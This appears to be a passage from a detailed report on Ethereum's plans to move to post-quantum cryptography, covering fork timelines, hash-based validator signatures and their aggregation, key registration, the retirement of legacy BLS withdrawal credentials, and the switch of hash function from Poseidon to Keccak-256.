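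Eli Ben-Sasson, chief executive of StarkWare, called even the original date of 2029 "too late" and warned that deadlines could slip. StarkWare builds hash-based proof systems, so it stands to gain from a rush towards them. But his warning about deadlines is sound, and Glamsterdam's has since slipped too.

### 2027: Ethlabs and pqai27

Ethlabs published pqai27 on 11 November, after discussions with core developers at Devcon. Basis Desk's *Ethlabs Proposes Ethereum Post-Quantum Pivot for 2027* (2026) describes two stages. The first, "pqai-ready", would give Ethereum post-quantum consensus and every user account an accessible post-quantum path in 2027. The second, "pqai-scaled", is a stretch goal and would restore or increase the network's throughput.

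Separating the two is the most attractive part of the proposal. Much of the engineering goes into making bulky hash-based signatures efficient enough for a busy network. If elliptic-curve cryptography were broken, a slow Ethereum that could still verify ownership would be far better than a fast one that could not. The definition of "pqai-ready" requires more protection for consensus than the Foundation's fallback, which would protect it only partly. But the definition does not mention blobs, which the Foundation's target includes.

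Ethlabs also argues that everyone else's dates have moved, citing the US government's shift from 2035 to 2030 and Google's target of 2029. To show what AI can do to software, it cites an internal OpenAI model that found and patched roughly 1,000 vulnerabilities in Linux. These examples support hurrying in general better than they support 2027 in particular. Both of the outside dates are later than 2027, and new signatures would not remove bugs like the ones in Linux. Ethlabs proposes to address such bugs separately, by hardening Ethereum's clients with formal verification and keeping several independent versions of them.

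The researcher Barnabé Monnot said that the pqai27 proposal was Ethlabs' own position and that those involved had not agreed on its place among the network's priorities for 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Monnot Says Ethlabs Sets pqai27 as Top 2027 Priority* (2026). Developers discussed the urgency of the threats on the All Core Developers call of 12 November. Monnot described the threats as growing but uncertain, and said that AI progress on components relevant to the defenses was one reason for Ethlabs' focus. AI may therefore speed up work on the defenses while also leaving less time to complete it.

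### How fast the forks would have to come

All of these plans start from Glamsterdam, which is late. In November 2025, the Ethereum Foundation's *checkpoint 7* (2025) gave its timing as "some time in 2026". Daodu (2026) reported in *Ethereum's Glamsterdam Upgrade Slipped Again. Sepolia Now Targets October 6* that by September 2026 developers had missed one target for activating it on Sepolia, a public testnet, and had pushed back the mainnet window by months. Daodu also counted four unresolved problems on the private test networks and doubted the new date.

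The next problem was gas, the unit in which Ethereum charges for computation. Smith (2026) reports in *Ethereum's Glamsterdam Upgrade May Slip Into 2027* that Glamsterdam would change the price of some operations, and that developers were investigating whether this could break or disrupt thousands of existing smart contracts. A contract may, for example, set aside a fixed amount of gas for a step. If the step becomes more expensive, the contract can fail even though its code hasn't changed. The post-quantum forks will have to work with the same contracts, most of which were written without planning for a change in cryptography.

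On 26 November, developers agreed to activate Glamsterdam on Hoodi, another public testnet, on 15 December. They left the mainnet date open, as EconoTimes' *Ethereum's Glamsterdam Upgrade Set for Dec. 15 Hoodi Testnet Activation* (2026) reported. The usual minimum waits are 14 days on a testnet and 30 more before mainnet, so the earliest mainnet date would be 28 January 2027.

The Foundation had assumed December 2026. Five forks in the 36 months from then to December 2029 means one every 7.2 months, a pace the Foundation itself called "quite aggressive". Reaching J* takes only three forks, or one every 12 months. The table repeats the calculation for the end of January and for a further two-month slip.

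| Goal | Forks needed | Months per fork if Glamsterdam ships in December 2026 | End of January 2027 | End of March 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full upgrade at L*, December 2029 | 5 | 7.2 | 7.0 | 6.6 |
| Full upgrade at K* after a swap, December 2029 | 4 | 9.0 | 8.8 | 8.3 |
| Fallback at J*, December 2029 | 3 | 12.0 | 11.7 | 11.0 |
| Drake's three forks, December 2028 | 3 | 8.0 | 7.7 | 7.0 |
| Three forks by mid-2028 | 3 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 5.0 |

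The usual time between forks should worry the planners more than Glamsterdam's latest delay, which makes little difference by itself. Shapella came about 7 months after the Merge, followed by Dencun after another 11 months, Pectra after 14 and Fusaka after 7, in December 2025. Glamsterdam will come at least 14 months after Fusaka. Completing the full upgrade by L* would require five seven-month gaps in a row, and Ethereum has had only two since the Merge, which were not consecutive.

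The average of those gaps, using the earliest date for Glamsterdam, is about 10.5 months. At that pace, J* would arrive in September 2029, K* in July 2030 and L* in June 2031. The fallback would be in place three months before the Foundation's deadline, and the full upgrade about a year and a half after it. Swapping K* and L* would bring the full upgrade forward by most of a year, which is a strong argument for the swap if the research is ready.

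This is only a rough forecast. The Foundation plans to overlap the forks, with researchers finishing the specification of I* and testing parts of later forks while client teams ship Hegotá. It has said it cannot meet the 2029 date by building them one after another. Overlapping would shorten the gaps, but it would require more cryptographers, client developers and security reviewers than any previous series of forks did. The later forks also contain larger changes than several of the forks in the average.

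Speeding up the Strawmap would not be enough to meet a 2027 deadline. The usual audits, testnets and final wait take at least 74 days per fork. Five forks in sequence would need at least 370 days for those steps alone, and only 337 days of 2027 remain after 28 January. Developers would have to put the essential changes into one or two forks. Two would mean a fork every five and a half months, a shorter gap than any since the Merge. One large fork in 11 months looks like a more realistic schedule, but it would combine changes that the Foundation had spread out so that teams could test them separately.

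### What Ethereum would give up

Ethlabs first withdrew a feature of its own, Quick Slots, from its plans for Hegotá. Quick Slots would shorten the 12-second interval between blocks. The case for faster slots is that users would see payments enter the chain sooner, and traders would spend less time acting on old prices. Monnot said that Ethlabs still intends to pursue them in 2028. Withdrawing the feature freed some of Ethlabs' staff for pqai27 and made it easier to ask others to drop theirs. Ethlabs may have given up less than it seems, though, because the Foundation had already said in September that its appetite for consensus features beyond FOCIL was "close to zero".

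FOCIL (Fork-choice enforced Inclusion Lists) is the harder case. It addresses the power of builders, the specialized businesses that assemble most of Ethereum's blocks. A builder can currently leave out a transaction it dislikes, perhaps because a government has asked it to. Under FOCIL, several validators would each publish a list of transactions they had seen waiting. Attesters would refuse to vote for a block that left out listed transactions without a valid reason, such as a lack of space. A builder acting alone could no longer keep someone off the network.

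Ethlabs does not object to that aim, but argues that developers should schedule FOCIL only if they can still meet the 2027 target with it. FOCIL could delay Hegotá, and developers could ship Frame Transactions sooner without it. Nobody has settled whether FOCIL would work with a proposed method of combining signatures or with a post-quantum version of Gasper, Ethereum's current consensus protocol. Compatibility seems the most serious concern, since client teams might build and test FOCIL in 2027 and then have to rebuild it for the new consensus design.

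FOCIL's supporters can reply that they have already waited once. Developers first considered it for Glamsterdam. In November 2025, some participants on the calls supported moving it to the following fork if developers made a credible commitment to include it there. Developers moved it in December, after what EtherWorld's *Highlights from the All Core Developers Consensus (ACDC) Call #171* described as an intense governance debate. *All Core Devs* (2026), the summary of a call on 19 February, reports that the team then confirmed its support for FOCIL as the main consensus feature of the next fork. After a second postponement, people would distrust the next such promise, and the post-quantum plan consists largely of promises about later forks.

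The Foundation made a broader case in September. It regards censorship resistance as one of the protocol's basic guarantees, alongside privacy and security, and wants FOCIL to protect private transactions so that builders cannot exclude people for using them. Unchained reported that the Foundation's review collected 397 grades on 62 proposals from nine client teams and individual experts, and that only FOCIL and Frame Transactions were rated "must-ship". The review is good evidence of many developers' views before pqai27, but weaker evidence of their views now, because the Foundation did not make the new cryptography its highest priority until 23 November.

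There is some tension in the Foundation's September position, because it opposed other consensus features for occupying the people needed for I* and J*, and FOCIL occupies the same people. The Foundation also described testing FOCIL together with Frame Transactions as a main part of Hegotá's engineering work. Dropping FOCIL would remove that work but would leave builders free to censor for at least one more fork. How much that delay matters depends on whether one expects the curves to fail in 2028 or in 2035.

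The Foundation's review has already turned down about 28 proposals for Hegotá, including one to taper the issuance of new ether. Research on faster finality, privacy, execution proofs and the storage of Ethereum's growing records now ranks below the post-quantum forks. Mandatory execution proofs would be delayed by one more fork if K* and L* swapped places.

### The January 2027 review

In September, the Foundation decided not to change its deadline until January, a sensible way to stop every new forecast from reopening the schedule. But it designed the review around quantum computers, before it named AI as the more urgent risk, and experts on quantum hardware can say little about how soon someone might find a better attack for ordinary computers.

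The Foundation may have other information. Drake has said that it created a team to study attacks on elliptic curves and gave the team access to undisclosed advanced AI models. If the team found nothing after a serious effort, that would be some reason to keep the longer schedule, though it would not prove the curves safe. A worrying result would be harder to use in public, because the Foundation would have to justify a faster schedule without helping an attacker.

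The review may also come too late to affect the choice about FOCIL. Client teams could begin work on Hegotá before the end of 2026, and the longer they work on FOCIL, the harder it will be to remove. The Foundation can recommend a new date in January, but developers on the All Core Developers calls will still have to agree on what goes into the fork, possibly while Glamsterdam is still on testnets.

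## Validators: replacing signatures that combine into one

Validators are probably the hardest part of Ethereum to move off elliptic curves, because the network can handle their votes only by combining their BLS signatures.

Suppose two validators with private keys a and b sign the same vote. BLS hashes the vote to a point M on the curve, and each validator multiplies M by its private key to produce the signatures aM and bM. The signatures add up to (a + b)M and the public keys to (a + b)G. The combined signature is the one a validator with private key a + b would have made, so a node can check it against the combined public key in one step. The check uses a pairing, an operation on curve points that confirms both sums have the same multiplier, a + b, without revealing it.

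The Ethereum Foundation acknowledges that this built-in aggregation has no post-quantum equivalent. leanXMSS would therefore replace only the signing, and leanVM would have to combine the signatures.

### How leanXMSS signs a vote

In Lamport's scheme, the signer reveals one secret number for each bit of the message. leanXMSS uses hash chains so that each secret number can cover several bits. The validator hashes a secret value, hashes the result, and so on for seven steps, then publishes the last value. To sign the number 5, the validator reveals the value after five steps, and anyone can hash it twice more to check that the result matches the published value.

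One chain is not enough, because anyone who has seen the value at step 5 can hash it once and sign the number 6. leanXMSS spreads the vote's fingerprint over many chains and requires their positions to add up to a fixed total. *Exploring the Design Space for a Post-Quantum Public Key Registry* gives an example with four chains at positions 2, 3, 3 and 1, which must total 9. A forger can move the first chain forward to 3, but must then run the hash function backwards to move another chain back by one.

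The configuration on the test networks has 46 chains, with positions from 0 to 7 that must total exactly 200. Random positions would total 161 on average, so the signer mixes a fresh random number into the vote's hash and tries again until the total is right. Each attempt has roughly a 1 in 900 chance of succeeding, and the software allows 100,000 attempts. The high total means a verifier needs only 46 × 7 − 200 = 122 hashes to finish the chains, compared with 161 at the average. Longer chains would make signatures smaller but slower to check. Much of the research on the scheme concerns this trade-off, including a new encoding that Drake, Khovratovich and colleagues (2025) present in *Technical Note*.

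Each set of chains can safely sign only one vote, so a validator prepares 2^32 sets, about 4.3 billion. It hashes the ends of each set into a "leaf" and joins the leaves in pairs, through 32 levels, to a single root. The root and a 20-byte random value make up the validator's public key. To check a vote, a node:

1. hashes the vote with the signer's random number to get the chain positions, and checks their total;
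2. hashes each revealed value forward to the end of its chain;
3. hashes the ends together to get the leaf, and combines it with the 32 neighboring hashes supplied in the signature;
4. compares the result with the validator's registered root.

Each leaf corresponds to a slot, so the clock determines which one-time key comes next. At 12 seconds per slot, a validator's key lasts about 1,632 years. Most leaves will go unused, since a validator votes only once in 32 slots. The fixed schedule makes XMSS practical here. SPHINCS+, a hash-based scheme that doesn't need to keep track of used keys, takes about ten times as many hashes to verify.

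Most of the figures below date from June 2026.

| | BLS | leanXMSS |
|---|---|---|
| Public key | 48 bytes | 52 bytes |
| One signature | 96 bytes | 3,112 bytes |
| 1,000 signatures on the same vote, combined | 96 bytes | a proof of about 227 KiB |
| Secret to back up | 32 bytes | 32 bytes |
| Key file used for signing | about 1 kilobyte | tens of megabytes |
| Generating a key | a fraction of a second | hours on 8 to 16 processor cores |
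| Lifetime | no fixed limit | 2^32 slots |

Key generation is slow because the validator must compute the whole tree to find its root. With 46 chains of seven steps behind each leaf, that takes more than a trillion hashes. But key generation needs only a few megabytes of memory, because the software divides the tree into a top half and 65,536 smaller trees below it. Once the key is in use, the validator stores the top half and two of the smaller trees, each of which lasts about nine days. These stored hashes are not secret, and the validator can rebuild them from the 32-byte seed.

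The signature size in the table, 3,112 bytes, is not final. It assumes 64 chains, and by the same arithmetic the 46-chain version would take 2,524 bytes. The leanVM software uses a version of about 1.17 KiB, which would fit in a single 1,280-byte packet, the size every IPv6 link must be able to carry. Wagner compares this kind of compact signature with a more conservative design in *Comparing XMSS Parameters (conservative vs subMTU)*. The parameters also depend on the hash function, and developers have to settle both before validators can register keys.

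### Why old backups become dangerous

If a validator signs two different votes with the same one-time key, a forger gets two values from many of the chains and can hash forward from the earlier one, which may be enough to sign a third vote. *Exploring the Design Space* describes the damage as forged signatures for that leaf. *EIP-8310* (Shukla, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for storing these keys, describes the whole key as destroyed. The narrower description seems right for validators, since each slot has its own secrets, but it would be unwise to rely on it.

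Shukla and colleagues point out that three habits that are safe with BLS keys become unsafe with leanXMSS: treating a key file as unchanging, copying it freely, and restoring it from any backup. For example, an operator's server might fail just after it has voted. She restores yesterday's backup on a second machine, which has no record of that vote and votes differently in the same slot. With BLS, she might lose part of her deposit for the conflicting votes, but her private key would remain secret. With leanXMSS, she would also have revealed material that could be used to forge her signature, and there may be no immediate penalty to alert her.

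Ethereum's validators already keep a database that stops them from signing two different votes in one slot. Since each leaf belongs to a slot, the same database can prevent a leaf from being reused. Shukla and colleagues would require operators who move a key to another machine to move the database with it. The software would have to save its new position to disk before releasing a signature, so that a crash could not erase the record of a leaf it had just used. An operator could still safely recover a public key from the seed, but would need the latest records to sign again.

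Some signing tasks don't follow the slot schedule. A builder, for example, may sign many bids for the same block, so it needs a separate counter. If several machines share that work, each would get its own range of one-time keys and would have to stop signing once it had used them all.

### Proving the signatures instead of sending them

leanVM solves the size problem by replacing the signatures with a proof that they exist. It is a small virtual machine that runs the four verification steps above for every signature in a batch and produces a SNARK, a short proof that the checks succeeded. The proof comes with a list of bits, one per validator, showing who voted. Ethereum needs those names to pay rewards, count votes and punish cheating. The proof therefore has to establish that every validator marked on the list signed this particular vote, and not merely that enough validators did.

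The machine making the proof, called the prover, first records every step of the computation in a large table. Fixed rules connect the entries; for instance, the output of one hash must be the input of the next. The prover then encodes the table with an error-correcting code, which spreads any wrong entry over many places, and publishes a hash that commits it to the encoded table. A verifier checks a small random sample of the encoded table, and a prover that cheated would almost certainly fail this check. The method needs hash functions but no elliptic curves.

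Provers can also combine proofs. Checking a proof is a computation, so leanVM can check two proofs and produce one proof that both were valid. *EIP-8292* (Shukla, Singh and colleagues, 2026) proposes combining proofs in stages. Machines called aggregators first turn batches of signatures into proofs, then merge proofs that cover the same vote. Validators don't always agree on the latest block, so one slot may contain several different votes. The block's proposer merges the proofs for up to eight of these votes into a single proof for the block.

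Proof size grows slowly as signatures are added. Shukla and colleagues measured about 185 KiB for 125 signatures and 227 KiB for 1,000. Proving a batch of 1,000 took 11 seconds on two processor cores, 3.7 seconds on eight and 2.6 on sixteen. *Exploring the Design Space*, also from June, reports a faster rate of roughly 1,000 signatures per second on an Apple M4 Max, and less than a second to merge two proofs.

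A slot with 20,000 votes would need 20 batches of 1,000. Twenty of the 16-core machines could prove them all in 2.6 seconds. Merging 20 proofs in pairs takes five rounds, because the number falls from 20 to 10, 5, 3, 2 and 1. If each round took a second, proving and merging would take 7.6 seconds in total. Aggregation gets only part of a 12-second slot. Larger batches or merging more than two proofs at a time would reduce the number of rounds. These measurements predate the November recommendation of Keccak-256 as the hash function, which Danga reported is slower to prove than one of its rivals.

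The proof system adds a new risk, because a flaw in it could let an attacker fabricate votes from thousands of validators at once without forging any individual signature. Shukla and colleagues put leanVM's security at roughly 124 bits against ordinary computers and 62 against quantum ones, slightly below their targets of 128 and 64. The shortfall is small and developers are working on it. A mistake in the code is a greater worry because proof systems are complicated and this one is new.

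leanVM was not ready for production in early November, and its formal verification was unfinished, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum's leanVM Seeks to Bundle Post-Quantum Validator Signatures* (2026). The Foundation had nonetheless just moved post-quantum attestations forward to J* in its Strawmap. The August version had them at L*, with J* as a fallback, so the change would bring full protection for votes within three forks of Glamsterdam but leave less time to finish the software that makes those votes affordable.

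### The bytes in one slot

The table assumes a network of 640,000 validators, with 20,000 voting in each slot and all casting the same vote. The list of who voted takes 20,000 bits, or 2,500 bytes, in every case. The table uses the 3,112-byte signature and a 256 KiB proof, the size Shukla and colleagues want the network to spread in under a second.

| Method | Signatures or proof | Total with the list of voters | Total per day |
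|---|---|---|---|
| BLS, combined | 96 bytes | 2.6 kilobytes | 19 megabytes |
| leanXMSS, sent separately | 62.2 megabytes | 62.2 megabytes | 448 gigabytes |
| leanXMSS, one proof | 262 kilobytes | 265 kilobytes | 1.9 gigabytes |

The proof is about 235 times smaller than the raw signatures, but the total is still about 100 times larger than with BLS. That is a lot of data for a small part of each block, though an ordinary internet connection can handle it. By contrast, receiving one copy of the raw signatures would take about 41 megabits per second continuously, and nodes must also pass data on to their neighbors.

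Published estimates of the raw load vary because they assume different numbers of votes. Will Corcoran of the Foundation, quoted by MEXC, gave roughly 30 megabytes per slot, which corresponds to about 10,000 signatures. *Exploring the Design Space* gives more than 3 GiB, but assumes a million validators all vote in every slot. Under today's rules, they would each vote once per epoch, reducing the load to about 97 megabytes per slot. Any of these loads would be too much for many home internet connections.

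Raw signatures still have to travel across the network to an aggregator before they can be compressed. The plan is to divide validators among smaller networks called subnets, so that most aggregators handle only a share of the signatures. The number of subnets is undecided. With 64, each would carry about 313 votes per slot, or just under a megabyte. An aggregator covering every subnet would still receive all 62 megabytes.

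### What happens to people who stake at home

Corcoran worries that larger signatures would require more bandwidth, driving out home validators and leaving Ethereum less decentralized and less secure. A home validator typically runs on one modest computer and a household internet connection. If the new cryptography required a server in a data center, validator ownership could shift towards companies that already have such servers.

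The design protects home validators by separating voting from the heavy computation of combining signatures. They would sign their own votes, which takes little work, and check a single proof. Today the protocol secretly picks ordinary validators to combine BLS signatures. Under EIP-8292, any node could volunteer as an aggregator, with no minimum deposit, if its hardware could keep up. Operators with enough ether to run one validator per subnet, or 2,048 ether with 64 subnets, would be expected to cover all the subnets.

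Home validators would then depend on other people's machines to get their votes into blocks. An aggregator can't forge a vote unless the proof system is broken, but it can leave votes out. If all the aggregators on a subnet did this or went offline, the votes there would not reach the proposer. If enough subnets failed, the chain would stop finalizing. One honest aggregator with a fast enough machine could include the missing votes, which is a good reason to keep the role open to anyone.

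Nobody has decided whether to pay these volunteers. Shukla and colleagues acknowledge that relying on goodwill is riskier when the work is expensive. Large staking companies have some reason to run aggregators anyway, because they earn rewards only when their own votes get into blocks, but they have less reason to include strangers' votes. Explicit payment would help, but it could also start a hardware race that the best-equipped operators would win. The Foundation's researchers hope to limit such a race by setting targets for proof size and proving time. These targets are optional, and every increase in the number of votes will make them harder to meet.

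### The case for lattices

Lattice-based signatures, which rely on the difficulty of finding short distances in a grid with hundreds of dimensions, have advantages for validators. A signature from Falcon, one of the schemes the US selected as a standard, takes about 666 bytes. Falcon keys are reusable, so restoring an old backup is harmless, and generating a key does not take hours. Lattices also retain some of the algebra that makes BLS convenient. This helps operators who split one validator's key among several machines so that no machine can sign alone, which is much harder to do with hash-based signatures.

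Lattice-based signatures can also produce smaller aggregate proofs. *Lattice-based signature aggregation*, a thread on Ethereum's research forum, discusses a proof of 74 KB, about a third the size of leanVM's, but it takes 2.65 seconds to verify. That is a little over a fifth of today's slot, though one participant said it was longer than a slot and called it the real bottleneck. Every node would have to spend that time, including the home computers the design is meant to protect. The same participant suggested accepting signatures first and checking them afterwards, with a period for challenges. That would work better for payments between rollups than for finality, where nodes need to know whether two-thirds of the votes are real before anybody relies on them.

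The main published argument for hash-based signatures is caution. They rest on weaker assumptions than the cryptography already in use, as conduition (2026) argued in *PQC* when Bitcoin developers faced the same choice. Ethereum depends on hash functions whichever scheme it chooses, and a lattice scheme would add a second assumption that could fail independently. Designers can choose larger parameters for safety, but this makes keys and signatures larger. Blockstream's *Lattice signatures for Bitcoin* calculates that moving Dilithium, the simplest of the main lattice schemes, up one security category adds about 1.5 kB to the combined size of its key and signature.

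Hash-based signatures also have smaller public keys, which every node has to keep. A million Falcon public keys, at about 897 bytes each, would take up about 897 megabytes, compared with 52 megabytes for leanXMSS.

This caution would add complexity elsewhere in Ethereum, because a hash-based signature is easy to understand but the proof system needed to compress thousands of them is not. Lattices offer small, reusable signatures but require trust in harder mathematics. Anthropic's November result against structured lattices makes relying on that mathematics less attractive. Even so, Thomas Coratger, who leads the Foundation's post-quantum team, wrote in the discussion of the key registry that the signature scheme was not completely settled. His team would have to consider a new scheme if its signatures combined much more easily.

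### Registering keys before anyone uses them

Validators need a hard fork to switch signature schemes because nodes have to agree on which votes count. If some nodes accepted leanXMSS votes and others accepted only BLS votes, one group could count the two-thirds needed to finalize a checkpoint while the other did not, and the chain could split. The Ethereum Foundation wants validator cryptography to change only when clearly necessary.

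The new keys can be in place well before the switch. Validators will have to retrieve secrets from offline storage and run a program for several hours, so it would be unwise to make them all do it in the final week. The planned registry would let them spread out that work while still voting with BLS.

For most validators, the address that can withdraw the deposit would authorize the new key. The validator would also include one leanXMSS signature as evidence that the key works. Without that signature, a validator whose key-generation software had failed might not find out until the fork, years later, when its votes stopped counting.

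*Exploring the Design Space* suggests accepting at most 16 registrations per block. At that rate a million validators would need 62,500 blocks, or just under nine days if the queue were always full and no proposer missed a slot. Most people will not register that promptly. The researchers have considered temporarily raising rewards for early registrants and, near the deadline, imposing penalties or forced exits on those who still haven't registered.

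Readers of the proposal found gaps. Some withdrawal addresses belong to smart contracts, which have no private key and cannot sign the authorization. One suggestion is to have the contract send a request instead, as contracts already can to make a validator exit. A stolen key would also keep working until its leaves ran out, and they last 1,632 years. The registry therefore needs a way to cancel a key, and the withdrawal address is the obvious candidate to control cancellation.

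A more basic objection was that validators didn't need to register leanXMSS keys yet. With familiar tools, operators could already create fresh BLS keys and publish only their hashes, then use each key once to authorize whatever scheme Ethereum eventually chose. But revealing a BLS key after elliptic curves had failed would expose it when attackers could break it, and validators would still have to generate their real keys in a hurry. Early leanXMSS registration seems better once developers have fixed the hash function and parameters.

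The contract that accepts new validators' deposits must also change, because its code fixes the sizes of BLS keys and signatures. Crowdfund Insider's *Ethereum (ETH) Researchers Draft a Deposit-Contract Overhaul* describes a replacement that would accept credentials of up to 8,192 bytes, with a label for the signature scheme. Developers could later close the new contract permanently to new BLS validators while existing ones kept running.

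Ethereum also uses BLS signatures to generate random numbers. A validator has only one valid BLS signature for a given epoch number, so a proposer can't try several and publish the most favorable. With leanXMSS, the signer chooses fresh randomness for each signature, so a proposer could try several. A draft Ethereum Improvement Proposal would have each validator commit in advance to a chain of hashes and reveal them one at a time. As today, a proposer who disliked the next value could withhold it only by giving up the block.

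### The validators with old withdrawal keys

According to *EIP-8365*, about 9,300 early validators still have withdrawal credentials based on a BLS key instead of an Ethereum address. They hold roughly 343,000 ether. Their owners have been able to convert to an ordinary address since 2023, but conversions have stalled. Several hundred of them have probably lost their keys.

EIP-8365 would remove these validators from duty at a limited rate and stop accepting new ones of the same type. Their owners could still convert and recover the full balance. ensi321, the developer who submitted it, argues that these validators can't register post-quantum keys and that supporting their old credentials indefinitely would require special machinery for very few users.

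DeprecateBLS, a group formed to help people with lost withdrawal keys, counts 46,017 ether in validators it considers lost. One participant in the discussion objected that these owners can still earn fees by proposing blocks, because the fees go to a separate address, and that the proposal would end this income without returning their deposits. ensi321 replied that the income averages only about 0.04 ether a year per validator. Another 0.77 ether in rewards goes each year into a balance the owner can't withdraw.

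*Deprecating BLS*, a rival proposal, would return the money to the address that made the original deposit. Three staking companies with 2,907 of the affected validators support it. But anyone can make a deposit for any validator, and several addresses may have contributed to the same one. Some customers also deposited through a company whose address they don't control, so the rule could send their money to the wrong person.

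Someone who can break elliptic curves could not easily steal these deposits, because the credential contains only a hash of the BLS withdrawal key, and the key stays hidden until the owner asks to convert. Converting after the curves had failed would reveal the key, so ensi321 wants owners to convert before then.

The companion proposal, *EIP-8367*, is much harsher. It would steadily reduce each unconverted balance to zero over several years, so that Ethereum could delete the old credentials by the time of the post-quantum switch. An owner could stop the reduction at any point by converting. Someone who has lost the key would no longer have any chance of recovering the balance later. Someone who still has the key but has not followed the news would lose money that was safe before. Developers could adopt EIP-8365 first and decide on EIP-8367 later, since they can retire the validators without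 taking their deposits.

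## Choosing one hash function: from Poseidon to Keccak-256

Developers must choose a hash function before validators can register leanXMSS keys, and the choice also affects the rest of Ethereum. *The Ethereum Foundation Spent Eight Years on a Hash* (Ivezic, 2026) describes Drake's July 2025 proposal to build all three layers of the protocol on hashes, which would secure validators' signatures, blob commitments, and the proofs that spare nodes from rerunning every transaction. A flaw in the hash function would then affect every layer. An attacker who could find two inputs with the same hash might commit to one version of a blob and publish another, and one who could work out an input from its hash might recover the secrets that validators and account owners use to sign.

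On 24 November 2026, in *PQAI #1*, the Foundation's researchers recommended Keccak-256, which Ethereum has used since its launch in 2015. Until August, the plan was to use the much newer Poseidon.

### Why Poseidon was the favorite

Many SNARKs represent a computation as additions and multiplications of whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime. Conventional hash functions such as SHA2-256 work on individual bits, and translating them into that arithmetic is expensive. A common step is XOR, which compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ. For bits a and b, a prover can write XOR as

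a + b − 2ab,

but it must also show that a and b really are bits, for instance by checking that a(a − 1) = 0, which is true only of 0 and 1. SHA2-256 combines 32 bits at a time, over and over. Proving one compression, the step that mixes in 64 bytes of data, can take tens of thousands of such equations.

In *Poseidon*, Grassi, Khovratovich and colleagues proposed a hash function that works directly on the prover's large numbers, so it needs no translation. Each round adds constants, raises numbers to a small power and mixes the results. Cubing a number takes two multiplications, whether the number has one bit or 31. Most rounds raise only one number to the power, which saves more work. Ivezic puts the total at hundreds of equations, typically 10 to 100 times fewer than a conventional hash needs.

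Ethereum would have to prove thousands of signatures in every slot, so this saving shaped the design. leanVM's developers chose its prime partly to suit Poseidon2, a faster version of Poseidon from 2023, and added special instructions for it to the machine. *LeanDA*, a design for replacing blob commitments, used Poseidon too.

However, Poseidon is a fairly short list of equations, and the Foundation had preferred hashes partly because they lack that kind of structure. a16z crypto's *Entering the era of lattice SNARKs* argues that hash-based proofs are the conservative choice only if the hash is not algebraic. The firm is developing a lattice-based rival, but it is right about this, because with Poseidon, Ethereum would have replaced one kind of algebra with another, less familiar kind.

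### Paying researchers to attack it

In November 2024 the Foundation began paying cryptographers to look for weaknesses in Poseidon. It announced up to roughly $1.36 million in bounties, research grants and a collision prize, and held six workshops. Khovratovich (2026) wrote in *Poseidon Initiative* that public scrutiny of a hash function takes "years, not months", and that the field of hashes designed for proof systems dates only from about 2016.

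Most of the bounties were for attacks on weakened versions with fewer rounds. In one series of challenges, the record rose from seven partial rounds in early June 2026 to twelve by late July. In April, a researcher claimed $32,000 for a partial collision (two inputs whose outputs agree in some places but not all) in the full-round version of the original Poseidon. Nobody has published a practical break of a full-strength version with recommended settings.

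The program did not produce a reliable estimate of how much computation such a break would take. On its grant page, the Foundation asked for a better formula for one important class of attacks because existing estimates were very imprecise. Poseidon2 also fared worse than the original. In February 2026 Buterin wrote that it might need extra rounds or developers might have to return to the original. He therefore opposed making Poseidon a built-in operation for smart contracts. If developers later abandoned that version, every client team would still have to maintain it.

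### Provers that work in bits

Drake announced on 13 August that the Foundation was dropping Poseidon as the hash function for Ethereum's core protocol and would move to "SHA or BLAKE" because provers had changed. Researchers had spent years designing hashes to suit SNARKs, and Drake now thought they should have done the opposite.

The newer provers use arithmetic built on the prime 2, in which 1 + 1 = 0. Adding two bits is then XOR, and multiplying them is AND, which gives 1 only if both bits are 1. A prover can therefore follow a conventional hash almost step by step, without the −2ab correction or the check that each value is a bit.

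In June, *Flock* (Bünz, Rothblum and Wang, 2026) reported that such a prover, running on one core of an Apple M4 Max, could prove about 82,000 BLAKE3 compressions, 42,000 SHA2-256 compressions or 30,000 Keccak permutations per second. Proving took less than 250 times as long as computing the hashes. Rothblum compares this with overheads of ten thousand to a million times for systems that can prove any program. Flock is much less flexible, since it proves many copies of one fixed circuit, and its developers advise against using it in production.

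Rothblum also argues that Poseidon locks designers in, because it is efficient to prove only when the prover uses the right prime. Changing the prover later can therefore remove the reason for choosing Poseidon, while a conventional hash stays the same when provers change. Rothblum knew both approaches, as a co-developer of Flock and an adviser to the Poseidon program.

Drake spoke of about a million conventional hashes per second on a laptop, which Ivezic points out exceeded any published Flock benchmark. Part of the difference came from a project that used AI to optimize proving code and had published no methodology. By November the Foundation's researchers had their own figures. Danga reports about 2.2 million compressions per second for BLAKE3 on a cloud machine with 16 virtual processors, and just over 500,000 for Keccak, which the researchers chose.

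### The five candidates

According to Danga, the Foundation wanted "the largest public body of cryptanalysis" and a wide security margin. The table compares the candidates. The proving speeds come from *BinarySpartan* (Setty, 2026) because Setty ran three of the functions on the same machine, using 12 cores of an M4 Max. A dash means he did not test the function.

| | Open to public attack since | Safety margin | Speed without a proof | Operations proved per second | Use in Ethereum today |
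|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poseidon/Poseidon2 | 2019/2023 | Cost of a full attack is uncertain | Slow | — | None in the core protocol |
| BLAKE3 | 2020 | 7 rounds | Fastest of the five | 872,000 | None |
| BLAKE2 | 2012 | 10 or 12 rounds, depending on version | Slower than BLAKE3 | — | Built-in operation for contracts |
| SHA2-256 | 2001 | 64 short rounds | Faster than Keccak-256 | 401,000 | Mainly on the validators' side |
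| Keccak-256 | 2008 | 24 rounds | Slower than SHA2-256 | 287,000 | Addresses and the record of balances |

A round of Keccak does far more than a round of SHA2-256, so the share of rounds attackers have broken is a more useful comparison than the number. By 2024, cryptographers had produced practical collisions for about five of the 24 rounds in standard versions of Keccak, compared with 31 of the 64 in SHA2-256. Neither result threatens the full function, but Keccak has a larger security margin.

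Keccak won the US government's open competition for a new hash standard in 2012, after cryptographers had spent years attacking the entries. Ethereum's version differs from the final standard, SHA3-256, only in how it pads its input.

Keccak is slow to prove because each permutation uses 38,400 single-bit AND operations, 1,600 per round, while a BLAKE3 compression needs roughly 10,000. But a Keccak permutation can take in 136 bytes of data, compared with 64 for a BLAKE3 compression. At Setty's speeds, a prover handles three times as many BLAKE3 compressions as Keccak permutations per second, but only about 1.4 times as much data. The threefold gap is the relevant one for signatures because most of the hashes in leanXMSS are short.

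### Is Keccak fast enough?

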